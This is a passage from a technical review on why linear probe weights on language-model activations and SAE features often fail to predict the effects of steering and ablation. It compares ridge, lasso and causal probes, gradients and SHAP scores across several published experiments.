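DAS should have a low loss because it trains on that loss, so ridge's result is more informative. Emneby and colleagues fitted each ridge probe to the labels alone, for about a dozen values of lambda, and used interventions only to pick the best value. They picked and evaluated on the same data, so the figures slightly overstate ridge's performance. But choosing among a dozen candidates can't explain why one of them is within 30 degrees of the DAS direction, because two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are almost always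 close to 90 degrees apart.

The intervention losses matter more than the angles. If many directions have the same effect on behaviour, as Venkatesh and Kurapath argue, a probe could lie far from the one DAS finds and still steer well. The least-squares probes fail because their edits don't change the output. To test whether several inert directions work in combination, Emneby and colleagues ran DAS on Llama within the span of the 100 principal directions with the largest least-squares weights. DAS found no direction there that changed the output.

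As lambda increases from zero, the prediction error on the fitting data always rises, while the intervention loss falls and then rises again. On Llama, the best lambda was 10,000. The top principal direction has about 6,700 times the variance of the resulting probe direction, and the probe puts little weight on that principal direction, so the probe direction is not just the one that varies most.

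#### Why held-out accuracy is an unreliable warning

On Llama, testing on new examples reveals the problem with the least-squares probe. With a fifth of the prompts held out, its error rises from 0.05 on the training prompts to 0.38 on the held-out prompts, while the ridge probe's error hardly changes (0.27 and 0.28). Overfitting is enough to explain this. For 4,096 weights and 6,400 training examples, a standard approximation gives a ratio of test error to training error of 1/(1 − 4,096/6,400)², or 7.7, which is close to the observed ratio.

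The same approximation suggests that least squares with unlimited data would reach an error of about 0.14, half of ridge's. Some of Llama's quiet directions may therefore carry information about birth years. The covariances also support this, since Emneby and colleagues found 120 principal directions with a covariance more than three standard errors from zero, and pure noise would produce about 11. With a larger dataset, the least-squares probe might predict birth years fairly well on held-out prompts without steering any better.

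In the toy transformer, the least-squares probe's error on held-out sequences is less than a tenth of the ridge probe's (0.00043 against 0.0049), but it still doesn't steer the model. Most directions in the probed activation can have hardly any effect on the output, because the activation has 64 dimensions and is at the final normalisation, after which little remains except a linear map to the scores of three symbols. A single direction with a variance of 10⁻¹⁸ holds 91.5 per cent of the probe's squared weight, and a variance that small may be no more than rounding error in the stored activations. The toy model is thus an extreme case, but it shows that a probe can generalise well from information that the network never uses.

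Of the two tests, only the one on the toy model checks the size of the weights as well as their direction, because its edit depends on the probe's own scale. On Llama, the swap uses a unit-length direction and takes its distance from the source prompt, so nobody has checked whether the ridge weights give the right distance there.

The theory covers regression on a continuous target, but most probes used in practice are logistic. In logistic regression, an example's influence depends on its predicted probability, so the fit does not split into a separate problem for each direction and the formula for w no longer applies. Emneby and colleagues leave to future work a logistic version of the theory and a logistic sweep that chooses lambda by intervention.

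### From discriminant weights to the mean difference

For two-class labels there is more evidence, because a ridge penalty traces a path between two familiar directions. The covariance between the activations and a 0-or-1 label is proportional to μ_1 − μ_0, the difference between the class means. A large lambda therefore yields the mean difference. With lambda = 0 and enough data, the result is the linear discriminant, which divides out the spread within each class. In between,

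w is proportional to (Σ_W + (lambda/n)·I)⁻¹·(μ_1 − μ_0)

where Σ_W is the average covariance within the classes and I is the identity matrix. This is the family that Sadeghi and Becker used in the comparison of probing and steering described earlier, although they write a single constant for lambda/n and do not present it as regression. The ridge formula has the total covariance in place of Σ_W, but the extra part, which comes from the gap between the classes, changes only the length of w. Their comparison and the sweep by Emneby and colleagues thus follow the same kind of path, one for classes and the other for a number.

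Suppose two features are uncorrelated within each class. The class means differ by 1 on feature 1, which has a within-class variance of 4, and by 0.1 on feature 2, which has a within-class variance of 0.01. Feature 2 separates the classes better because its means are one standard deviation apart, compared with half a standard deviation for feature 1.

| lambda/n | Weight of feature 2 relative to feature 1 | AUROC |
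|---|---|---|
| 0 (discriminant) | 40 | 0.79 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| Infinite (mean difference) | 0.1 | 0.64 |

The relative weight halves from the first row to the second, but the AUROC falls by only 0.01 (for normally distributed activations). In the last two rows, the relative weights differ by a factor of five, but the probes are also almost equally accurate. A planner therefore can't determine which ratio to use from the probe's accuracy.

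In the three models Sadeghi and Becker tested, probes performed best near λ/n = τ, where τ is the average within-class variance per dimension. The probes' AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 there and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering was strongest with λ/n between 10τ and 316τ. The steering optimum was nearer the mean difference than the probing optimum was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The same was true in the four cases where the researchers could make a fair comparison after replacing addition with a rotation of the activation.

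Simple geometry accounts for much of the pattern. If only the part of an edit along the mean difference affects behaviour, a direction's effect is its cosine with the mean difference times the strength that the limit on side effects allows. Near the best probe, the cosine was only 0.25 to 0.46, and the limit allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as one along the mean difference. Across the whole family, the predicted and measured curves had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00. The predictions were too low throughout for Gemma, whose mean difference has a large component that neither detects the concept nor steers.

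For sentiment, the strong steering effects near the best probe came largely from using different texts for fitting and steering. Using the same texts for both reduced the effect of the direction at τ from 76 to 100 per cent of the mean difference's effect to 22 to 54 per cent.

These results don't support using one fixed penalty across models. The average variance per dimension, τ, was about 0.01 in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma, so the same lambda/n could be a heavy penalty in one model and negligible in the other. Setting the penalty as a fixed multiple of τ may not work across experiments either. In the birth-year experiment, the variance of the top principal direction is enough by itself to put τ above 6, so the best penalty, 1.25, was at most about a fifth of τ. Sadeghi and Becker's best steering directions had penalties of at least ten times τ. The experiments differ in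 model, target and measure of success, but the discrepancy is a reason to try a range of penalties.

The family also leaves out some probes that people use. Sadeghi and Becker had fewer examples than dimensions, so their estimate of Σ_W has no inverse and the path doesn't end at the true discriminant. An ordinary logistic probe, also with fewer examples than dimensions, instead approaches the direction that leaves the widest margin between the classes as its penalty goes to zero.

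### Probes restricted to directions with an effect

Ridge uses variance in the data as a stand-in for relevance to the output. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measure that relevance in the model itself. Moving the activation slightly along a unit direction v changes the logit of every token. They define the capacity of v as the standard deviation of these changes, with each token weighted by its probability. If every logit rises by the same amount, the probabilities stay as they were and the capacity is zero. In symbols,

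capacity² = v·G·v,  G = Jᵀ·(diag(p) − p·pᵀ)·J

where p is the list of token probabilities, diag(p) is the matrix with p on its diagonal, J is the matrix of slopes of the logits with respect to the activation, and ᵀ marks a transpose. Most of the capacity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model, or about one per cent of the residual stream's dimensions.

To train what they call a causal probe, Shafran and Geva average G over the training examples, counting effects on the current prediction and up to seven later ones. They keep the 128 directions with the most capacity. Then they fit a logistic probe as usual, but after every training step they project its weights back into the space those directions span.

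A comparison of causal and standard probes covered 50 concepts in four models, at five depths in each. A language model rated the steered text for how well it expressed the concept and how fluent it was, and the steering score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings. Causal probes raised the median score by 118 per cent in Gemma-2-9B, 57 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B, 23 per cent in Mistral-7B and 17 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, but median accuracy at detecting the concept fell from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent. Much of the standard probes' weight was therefore on directions that help prediction slightly but have little effect on steering.

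Causal probes' gain over standard probes is large partly because the standard probe is a weak baseline. The mean difference had 26 per cent more capacity than the standard probes, and causal probes often steered only about as well as the mean difference. Shafran and Geva did not compare causal probes with a ridge probe whose penalty was tuned for steering, so it's unclear how much this simpler correction would have achieved. The two corrections can also disagree about which directions to keep. Ridge keeps a direction that varies a lot but has no effect, and suppresses one that hardly varies but has a strong effect, while the restriction to high capacity suppresses the first and keeps the second.

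High capacity means that an edit changes the output, not that it changes it as intended. In Shafran and Geva's analysis, the first-order change in the probability of a concept's tokens is the product of three factors:

- capacity
- responsiveness, which is √(P(1 − P)) if P is the total probability of those tokens
- alignment, the correlation between the logit changes and whether a token belongs to the concept

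A causal probe guarantees capacity but not alignment. In one example, the prompt says that box A is blue and box B is green, then asks for box A's colour. Steering towards "green" had more than three times as much capacity at the final token as at earlier ones. But alignment was 0.14 at the final token and 0.88 at the word "green", and steering at "green" had 3.2 times the effect of steering at the final token. Alignment can also be negative, in which case the edit suppresses the concept.

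For planning, causal probes have two further drawbacks. Shafran and Geva scaled each direction to length one and chose the strength by trying 14 values, so their results support the probes' directions but not the sizes of the weights. Computing G also takes repeated passes through the model for derivatives, and anyone who can do that can get sensitivities from gradients without fitting a probe.

### L1 penalties and overlapping features

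Surrogates on SAE features are often fit with an L1 penalty, which adds a constant κ times the sum of the absolute weights to the error. Linear regression with this penalty is called the lasso. It sets most weights to zero, but when several features carry the same information, which of them keep nonzero weights can be close to arbitrary.

Suppose features 1 and 2 have nearly equal activations on every prompt, and the score rises by 1 when both rise by 1. Any two weights that add up to 1 then predict the score almost equally well. Ridge splits the weight evenly because it penalizes the sum of the squared weights, and 0.5² + 0.5² is less than 1². The L1 penalty is the same for every split between (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the split depends on chance variation in the sample, and usually one feature gets nearly all the weight. The table compares the two fits with three possible sets of true effects,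 ignoring the slight shrinkage that both penalties cause.

| Features that later layers use | Causal sensitivities | L1 weights, if feature 1 survives | Ridge weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 only | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Feature 2 only | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Both equally | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

In the second row, a plan based on the L1 weights edits a feature with no effect and leaves out the one that matters. This is an example of what Guo and colleagues call the omitted-variable term. In the third row, the same plan produces half the predicted change. The ridge weights are correct only in the third row. Both fits correctly predict what happens when the two features rise together, so a planner who can't tell which features have an effect is safer editing them as a group.

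In *Cluster Stability Selection*, Faletto and Bien (2022) prove that the lasso can choose arbitrarily between correlated variables. Their target depends on a hidden variable and, less strongly, on a directly observed one. The data include two noisy copies of the hidden variable. As the penalty decreases from a very high value, the lasso with high probability selects one of the copies first, then the directly observed variable, before it selects the other copy. The two copies are equally likely to be selected first.

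A common safeguard is to refit on many random halves of the data and keep the features that are selected most often. This can backfire when features are correlated. If ten features are equally good copies of each other, each is selected in about a tenth of the fits, so all ten can rank below a weaker feature that has no copies. In one of Faletto and Bien's simulations, many of the weak features outranked the copies. They propose counting how often at least one member of a group of correlated features is selected, which requires knowing or estimating the groups.

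The choice between two correlated features matters more for some edits than for others. If their decoder directions are nearly parallel, adding one has almost the same effect as adding the other. If they are active together but point in different directions, adding the wrong one can make the intervention fail. Ablation is more sensitive to the choice, because removing only the feature that the fit kept leaves the other feature carrying the same information. The features' units also affect which one is selected. If feature 2 always has twice the activation of feature 1, it needs only half the weight for the same prediction, and the L1 penalty favours it for that reason alone.

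SAEs also divide concepts into features that are not copies of each other. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes feature splitting, in which one feature of a small SAE becomes two or more in a larger one. For example, one SAE has separate features for words that start with "L" and words that start with "l". The paper detects splits with probes limited to k features. If the probe becomes much more accurate when k goes from 1 to 2, the second feature is probably part of a split.

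Since split features can be active on different tokens, dropping one loses information, but a strong enough penalty still drops the rarer one. For uncorrelated features, with half the mean squared error as the measure of fit, the L1 weight is

w = (cov − κ) / variance, if cov is greater than κ

and zero if cov is between −κ and κ. Take two features whose activation is always 0 or 1 and which both raise the score by exactly 1. One is active on 20 per cent of prompts and the other on 2 per cent, so their variances, which here equal their covariances with the score, are 0.16 and 0.0196. With κ = 0.05, the common feature gets a weight of 0.69 and the rare one gets zero.

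Ridge has a milder form of the same problem. With lambda/n = 0.05, the weights are 0.76 and 0.28. The advice to penalise low-variance directions therefore applies less well to SAE features than to raw activations, because an SAE feature's low variance may only mean that the feature is rare. Scaling every feature to the same variance before fitting removes this bias, but it also gives more weight to chance correlations in features that are active on only a few prompts.

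*A is for Absorption* reports that a feature that seems to represent a whole category, such as words starting with "S", can be inactive on a seemingly arbitrary subset of those words because other features have absorbed its role there. Ablating the category feature on those words has no effect, whatever its probe weight. Wider and sparser SAEs have more absorption.

Several methods make the selection less arbitrary. *Sparse Learning for Variable Selection with Structures and Nonlinearities* (2019) explains that the elastic net, which combines the L1 and ridge penalties, tends to keep correlated variables together with similar weights. The ordinary lasso may not distinguish a relevant variable from an irrelevant one that is highly correlated with it, so *A Stable Lasso* (2025) adjusts the penalty on each variable according to a ranking of predictive power that allows for correlations. A more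 stable method gives a planner the same list of features each time, but it still selects them for prediction, and the stability of the list is not evidence that later layers use those features.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) selects features for steering by taking those that rank highest on a statistical score and adding others that are very similar to them in representation space. The paper reports that the usual practice of taking only the top-ranked features is suboptimal on several text-generation tasks. However, adding these neighbours also makes the edit larger. For example, two unit-length decoder directions with a dot product of 0.9 have a sum of length 1.95. A fair test of whether the neighbours help therefore has to keep the total length of the edit the same.

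## Measured gaps between probe weights and steering effects

Overlapping features and regularisation penalties make errors in probe weights likely, but only experiments can show how large the errors are. Guo and colleagues compared the weights of one-feature probes with the effects of steering the same features in four language models. The steering effects were usually at most a few per cent of the weights.

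### The size of the gap

The four models are GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with one SAE at a middle layer. The eleven tasks range from recalling capitals and birthplaces to naming the last letter of a word and subtracting two-digit numbers. The behaviour score is the log-probability of the correct answer, measured in standard deviations within each task. For each feature, the probe weight is the slope of a regression that predicts this score from d_i·h alone, the projection of the last token's activation onto the feature's decoder direction.

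Guo and colleagues selected 756 feature-task pairs using FDFI, a feature-importance method that allows for dependence between features. They selected another 380 by taking the ten features with the largest weights in each task. They then took the measurements on prompts they had not used for selection.

For the FDFI features, the first-order effect of steering had a median of 2.8 to 4.6 per cent of the weight, depending on the model. For the features with the largest weights, the researchers also ran the edited model, moving each feature's projection up and down by a quarter of its standard deviation. These weights were about 130 to 400 times as large as the measured effects.

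| | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order effect as a share of the weight (FDFI features) | 4.6% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Weight divided by measured effect (largest weights) | 130 | 270 | 400 | 300 |
| The same ratio if noise were the only cause | 30 | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| Weight and first-order effect have opposite signs (largest weights) | 50% | 43% | 21% | 40% |
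| Gradient predicts the sign of an ablation effect (FDFI features) | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Probe predicts the sign of an ablation effect (FDFI features) | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |

Suppose a planner wants to raise the score by one standard deviation by editing a feature with a weight of 0.1. Based on the weight, the edit should be 10 units. If the first-order effect is 3.2 per cent of the weight, 10 units raise the score by about 0.03 standard deviations. The ratio of effect to weight differs between features, so multiplying every planned strength by a constant would not correct the plan. Even with the best constant for each model, the weights explained 28 per cent of the variation in measured effects in Gemma-2-9B and at most 3 per cent in the other three models.

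Gradients predicted the measured effects with an R² above 0.999. The edits were small, and the median edit changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%. At this scale the result is mainly a check that the code works, since a gradient is by definition the effect per unit step as the step size approaches zero.

Part of the gap is sampling noise. The regressions rely on groups of at most eleven prompts, and choosing the largest weights probably favours directions that vary little, whose weights are the least certain. Guo and colleagues simulated a case in which the true weights equal the first-order effects, so that any gap comes from estimation error. The largest estimated weights were still 30 to 100 times the effects. The ratio in the real data is four to five times higher, so noise does not explain all of it, but a planner whose probe has plenty of data should expect a gap smaller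 than a factor of 400. For the FDFI features, noise alone would put the median effect at 7 to 23 per cent of the weight, while they observed 3 to 5 per cent.

When the 1,136 gaps between probe weights and steering effects were tested individually, 404 were statistically significant, and the weight was larger than the effect in all but two of these. Some of the 404 may be false positives, because confidence intervals for one component of the gap were too narrow in simulations with SAE-like data.

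In three of the models, the gap also appeared with a second SAE of a different width. For this comparison, the researchers used only features that were active at the last token on at least a tenth of the selection prompts. The median effect was below 1 per cent of the weight with both SAEs, so features that rarely fire are not the main cause of the gap.

Each of these regressions uses one feature, whereas a planner's surrogate is usually a single classifier fitted to many features at once. Joint fitting can remove some of the error from correlated features, which is one of the three sources of disagreement that Guo and colleagues identify. But the features are so strongly correlated that joint estimates of their weights are imprecise. Guo and colleagues estimated the variance inflation factor, which is how many times larger the variance of a feature's weight becomes in a joint regression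 because of its correlation with the others. The median was between 78 and 142, which makes standard errors about 9 to 12 times as large as they would be for uncorrelated features. A penalty would reduce this variance but add bias. The factors of 130 to 400 therefore do not apply to a joint classifier, whose error could be much smaller or take a different form.

### How often the sign is wrong

An edit with the wrong sign moves the behaviour away from the target, which is worse than an edit of the wrong size. Among the features with the largest weights, the weight and the first-order effect had opposite signs in 21 to 50 per cent of cases. Noise alone could produce this, since 48 to 49 per cent of the signs were opposite in the simulation. The cases in which both quantities differ significantly from zero are better evidence. In these, the signs were opposite in 22 of 80 cases for the largest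 weights and in 27 of 141 for the FDFI features. A planner who used only clearly nonzero weights, on features with clear effects, would push about one feature in four or five the wrong way.

The probe looks much worse on ablation. Guo and colleagues zero-ablated the FDFI features one at a time, at every position except the first. The probe predicted the sign of the change in 17 to 35 per cent of cases, while gradients computed on the same prompt predicted it in 91 to 97 per cent.

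Random guessing would score higher than this, because a prediction of exactly zero counted as wrong whenever the real effect was not zero. The probe uses only the last token, so it predicts zero whenever the feature is inactive there. If its other predictions were right at least half the time, zeros must have made up at least 30 per cent of the predictions for Llama and at least 57 per cent for each of the other models.

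Another of their analyses separates missing predictions from wrong ones, using averages for each feature and task. Where the predicted change and the first-order effect were both above a small threshold, the signs agreed in 13 of 24 cases in GPT-2, 81 of 107 in Gemma-2-2B, 106 of 180 in Gemma-2-9B and 17 of 20 in Llama. The probe is therefore somewhat informative about signs when it makes a prediction. Even when the sign was right, though, the probe overstated the first-order effect by a median factor of 7.5 to 11.

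Averaging the probe's input over all prompt positions reduced the share of features for which the probe predicted no change from 9–53 per cent to 2 per cent or less, but most of the predictions that replaced those zeros were much too large. The first-order effect was still only 6 to 30 per cent of the predicted change, and the two had opposite signs in 16 to 54 per cent of cases. On the three larger models, the signs were wrong at least as often as with the original probe.

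Xie and Al-Moubayed found a rank correlation of 0.41 between signed steering effects in GPT-2 Small and the weights of a joint probe, the sparse logistic classifier of film reviews described earlier. If both quantities were normally distributed around zero, about 64 per cent of their signs would agree. This is similar to the agreement in the ablation breakdown above, although the probe, task and edit were all different. The sizes of the weights and effects can't be compared in the same way, because the probe predicts human labels and the measured effect is a difference between two of the model's logits.

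### Steps of one and five times the maximum activation

A practical edit has to be much larger than a quarter of a standard deviation. Guo and colleagues therefore repeated the steering, increasing each feature's existing activation by either its highest activation in the evaluation prompts or five times that amount.

For edits of one maximum activation, the first-order effect matched the sign of the measured effect in 93 to 98 per cent of cases, compared with 50 to 83 per cent for the probe weight. The first-order effect differed from the measured effect by more than half its own size in 4 to 24 per cent of cases. These edits were large enough to change the most likely first token of the answer in 2 to 22 per cent of runs.

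At five times the maximum, the edits changed that token in 15 to 68 per cent of runs. The first-order effect was now off by more than half in 39 to 74 per cent of cases. It was still closer to the measured effect than the weight was in at least 95 per cent of cases, but that is an easy standard to meet. A planner could not use either number to set the strength of such an edit.

The researchers' measure of the effect probably makes the linear prediction look better than it is. They took half the difference between steering up and steering down, which cancels any part of the response that is the same in both directions. If steering up raises the score by 3 and steering down raises it by 1, half the difference is 1. A linear prediction of 1 would then count as perfect, even though steering up, the edit a planner would make, raises the score by 3.

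### Choosing which features to edit

Probe weights that are useless for calculating doses could still rank the right features highest. Guo and colleagues tested this on 28 combinations of model and task, using only features that FDFI had already selected. For each combination, they checked which ranking gave first place to the feature with the largest steering response per unit.

| Step size | First-order effect | FDFI score | Probe weight | Expected by chance |
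|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 28 | 4 | 2 | 3.3 |
| One maximum activation | 16 | 3 | 1 | 3.3 |
| Five times the maximum | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3.3 |

The probe weight did no better than chance at any of these steps. The first-order effect identified the right feature in every combination at the small step, but its advantage had almost disappeared at the largest step. The gradients and the steering used the same prompts, which helps the first-order effect here.

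A further comparison avoids that overlap by choosing features on one part of the prompts and ablating them on prompts that were held back. The researchers used six selection rules, each to choose a set of up to ten features. Sets chosen by first-order effect changed the score by an average of 0.3 to 2.2 standard deviations, depending on the model, while sets chosen by probe weight changed it by less than 0.03. In all 28 combinations, the first-order sets also had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation or by a rank test.

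Some of this difference again comes from units, since the sets chosen by weight involved the smallest edits. But the sets chosen by first-order effect still had larger effects in every model after dividing by the size of the edit. The test measured the size of the change in the answer's log-probability, and a larger change is not always a better intervention. This measure also favoured the gradient-based rule, which chose each set to maximise the predicted size of the effect.

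The result is less clear in the comparison with FDFI, which uses no gradients. The first-order sets had larger effects in 23 of 28 combinations, but FDFI had larger effects on average in Gemma-2-2B, and the confidence interval for the overall difference includes zero. A ranking based only on observation can therefore be a reasonable way to find candidates, even if its scores don't indicate the strength of an edit.

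In their truth-probe experiment on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, Tiwari and colleagues ranked the SAE features by alignment with the probe, |c_i|, and by gradient sensitivity. They measured gradient sensitivity as the average absolute gradient of the "True" logit minus the "False" logit with respect to the feature's activation. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.10.

This low figure covers thousands of features that matter little in either ranking. Agreement is far above chance at the top of the lists. The two top-16 lists share 2 features, compared with 0.02 expected by chance, and the two top-200 lists share 22, compared with 2.4. Probe weights therefore do contain information about sensitivity, but selecting the 200 best-aligned features would still miss 178 of the 200 most sensitive ones.

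Ablating features high in both rankings changed 13 per cent of the answers with 16 features and 27 per cent with 54. Features high only in the probe's ranking changed 6 per cent, and random features changed 1 per cent. The order was the same in five repetitions. When the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested on the other half, the shared features changed 12.2 per cent and the probe-only features changed 8.5 per cent, a narrower gap.

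A comparison of sets of 16 features suggests that the gradient ranking alone does not explain the shared features' effect, even though these features have large gradients by definition.

| Features ablated | Answers changed | Relative change in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activation together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Highest alignment with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
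| Highest gradient sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Ablating the features with the largest gradients changed fewer than half as many answers as ablating the shared features, so this gradient ranking alone does not explain the effect. Gradients may still be a useful guide to ablation, because the ranking leaves out two things that determine what an ablation does.

The gradient ranking leaves out both how active a feature is and the sign of its effect. It had almost no correlation with the features' average activation (0.07). Because it uses absolute slopes, a set can include features that push the answer in opposite directions and cancel when removed together. This happened among the shared features, where removing the top 96 changed 31 per cent of the answers but removing all 126 changed only 10 per cent.

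Multiplying each signed gradient by the feature's activation would correct both omissions. This product correctly predicted the sign of the effect in 91 to 97 per cent of the ablations by Guo and colleagues. Tiwari and colleagues did not include it in their comparison, so it is unclear whether the probe adds anything to a proper gradient estimate.

The measure of success also hides some effects. The unedited model answered "True" to most of the 800 sampled statements, so an ablation that pushed towards "True" could change at most 90 answers, however strong it was. Ablating 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to the shared features carrying the truth signal that the probe detects. But ablating them changed the probe's output by only 5 per cent, much less than ablating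 the other probe-based sets did, so the features may affect the answer mainly through something other than that signal.

The best set in the table came from the learned mask described earlier and needed no gradients. For ablation, correcting the units helped more than adding gradient information in the form Tiwari and colleagues used.

They left out a logistic probe because the features with the largest weights changed with the penalty. Its training accuracy was at least 98 per cent at every setting, but of the top 30 features in the fit without a penalty, about 23 remained with a mild penalty and only about 4 with a strong one.

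### SHAP scores

If multiplying by activation helps, a more principled way of combining weights and activations might help further. SHAP, a common method for explaining a model's predictions, divides each prediction among the inputs. It starts with every input at a baseline value, switches the inputs to their real values one at a time, and averages each input's contribution over all possible orders. In a linear probe the order makes no difference, and the SHAP value of feature i is

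w_i·(z_i − m_i)

where m_i is the feature's average over a set of background examples. A feature with a weight of 0.5, an activation of 3 and an average of 1 has a SHAP value of 1.

This is the product of weight and activation difference that Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged over film reviews in the test described earlier. They also used a small neural network as the probe, for which SHAP and two gradient-based methods give different scores. The three methods agreed fairly well with one another, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. But their correlations with the size of the steering effects were only 0.20 to 0.28, and none predicted the sign.

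This test uses the probe's gradients, not the language model's, so the result does not contradict the success of gradients in the experiments by Guo and colleagues. All three methods explain the same probe, so if the probe differs from the language model, they can give matching results that all mispredict the effects of steering.

Because averaging over reviews may discard information about an effect's direction, Xie and Al-Moubayed also ablated features in 100 individual sentences. Among features active in a sentence, the linear probe's SHAP values for that sentence had an average correlation of 0.14 with the signed effects, compared with −0.31 for the averaged SHAP values. They conclude that SHAP values for single sentences better predict the direction of an effect, but a correlation of 0.14 is too low for planning interventions. The difference is also less certain than their test implies,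 because all 100 sentences shared the same averaged scores, so a chance error in those scores would affect the result for every sentence.

Another experiment used sentences in which the source of the sentiment was known. The researchers added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, or deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. Then they compared the scores with the effects of ablating individual features.

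| Score | Correlation after adding a clause | Correlation after deleting a word |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP value for the sentence | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Averaged SHAP value | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Raw probe weight | 0.17 | −0.10 |

Raw weights were the best predictors of the sign of steering effects but the worst predictors of ablation effects. This is plausible because the size of an ablation, unlike that of a steering intervention, depends on how active the feature is in the sentence. Every score is less accurate for deletion, perhaps because the features that represented the deleted word are no longer active, so ablating them does nothing.

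These correlations come from one small model and a probe that classified only 76 per cent of the reviews correctly. The behaviour score is a rough measure of sentiment, and moved in the expected direction in only 70 to 77 per cent of the edited sentences. When the researchers repeated the steering test on random samples of 20 features, none of the associations remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

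### Input features and output features

Arad and colleagues describe the gap without using a probe. They call a feature an input feature if it mainly captures patterns in the model's input, and an output feature if amplifying it has an understandable effect on the text the model generates. The feature for "primary" described at the start is a good input feature, and the one that promotes words for hair is a good output feature.

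Arad and colleagues give every feature an input score and an output score, both based on the tokens that the feature's decoder direction promotes most directly. The input score measures how well these tokens match those on which the feature is active, and the output score measures how much amplifying the feature favours them in the model's predictions. When they filtered out features with low output scores before steering, their results improved by a factor of two to three.

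A probe on SAE features gives weight to features whose activations predict its target, whether or not they are output features. If the target is a property of the prompt, such as its topic, the probe is likely to rely on input features. If the target comes from the model's own output, output features are more likely to receive weight, but input features that reliably precede the behaviour can predict it just as well.

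The "predict/control discrepancy" that Bhalla and colleagues discuss is the same problem for directions. The best direction for predicting a property may not be the best one for changing it. If the features are the wrong kind, a planner can filter them by output score and keep the rest of the method, but filtering doesn't correct wrong weights on the right features. The measurements by Guo and colleagues suggest that both problems occur, since the weights were far too large even for features whose ablation had a clear effect.

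Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) provide a comparison outside language models. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, they trained SAEs on a model that plans a car's path from a camera image, the car's recent motion and the intended route. They edited only the images, turning green lights red or adding stop signs or pedestrians, and recorded how much each feature's activation changed. Then they amplified the same features directly and measured the change in braking.

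The features' responses to the edited images had a correlation of 0.17 with their steering effects on braking, so the responses account for about 3 per cent of the variation in those effects. The signs matched in 61 per cent of cases. Gagvani and colleagues describe the relationship as positive but moderate, and note that some visually responsive features do not have a clear corresponding effect on braking.

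This comparison does not use probe weights, but it is relevant because the image edits rule out confounding in the data, a common explanation for why probes fail to predict steering effects. In natural data, a feature can appear to track red lights because it tracks slow traffic. Here only the image changed, so the red light caused the feature's response. That response is still of little use for predicting the feature's effect on the output, possibly because the features also depend on other things. The image alone explained 14 per cent of the variation in activations, compared with 26 per cent for the route and 24 per cent for the car's motion.

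The test has two weaknesses that could lower the correlation. It amplified each feature in the scenes where that feature was most active, which may not resemble the edited scenes, and flaws in the edited images could have activated unrelated features. The 61 per cent is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the features increased braking regardless of their visual response.

### Probe-derived directions that do steer

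A whole probe direction can steer a model effectively even when its individual weights are wrong. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the component along their truth probe's direction from the residual stream, 18.1 per cent of the answers changed. Removing only the 16 features that the mask selected changed almost as many, 17.6 per cent, while removing 16 random features changed fewer than 1 per cent. Emneby and colleagues' ridge probe is another example, as it came close to a direction trained on interventions.

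How the truth probe was made may help explain its success. It comes from a regression that predicts the activations from the label and from whether the statement contains a negation, whereas a classifier predicts the label from the activations. The probe's direction describes how activations differ between true and false statements, so it is closer to an activation pattern, or a difference between class means, than to a classifier's weights. Directions of that kind also worked better for steering in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments.

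Steering along a whole direction also changes correlated features together, so the total effect can be useful even if the probe divides the credit between them wrongly. This is a reason to trust a probe more for a single push along a direction that has been tested as a whole than for a plan that raises one feature and lowers another by amounts calculated from its weights.

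## Large edits, combined edits and later layers

A plan can fail even when the planner has the correct causal sensitivity for every feature, measured with very small edits. The planned edits are much larger than the test edits and change several features at once, and their result depends on how later layers and later tokens respond.

### Curvature

For an edit that adds t·d to the activation h, the second-order expansion of the score is

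F(h + t·d) ≈ F(h) + s·t + ½·k·t²

where s is the slope along d and k is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes as the edit grows. Take s = 0.5 and k = −0.1, and suppose the expansion is exact. A test with t = 0.1 raises the score by 0.0495, while the slope alone predicts 0.05, so the sensitivity looks almost perfect. To gain 2, the planner would choose t = 4, but the real gain is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2. A stronger edit hardly helps, because the gain peaks at 1.25 when t = 5 and then falls. No edit of this feature can reach the target.

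Measuring k as well as s lets a plan cover larger edits, but only up to a point. Guo and colleagues averaged upward and downward steering in a way that cancels the quadratic term, so the breakdown they found at five times the maximum activation must come from cubic and higher terms. For edits that large, a planner needs to know the whole curve of effect against edit size.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives such a shape for a simplified language model. Each context (the text so far) has its own freely trained vector, a single matrix maps these vectors to logits, and the trained model reproduces the next-token probabilities of its training data exactly. Concepts are non-overlapping sets of tokens, and each context belongs to one concept. The steering vector is the mean vector of contexts with the target concept minus the mean vector of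 contexts without it.

Let M(z) be the average log-probability of token z in the first group of contexts minus its average in the second. Steering with strength t then gives

p_t(z) = p_0(z)·e^(t·M(z)) / (sum of p_0(y)·e^(t·M(y)) over all tokens y)

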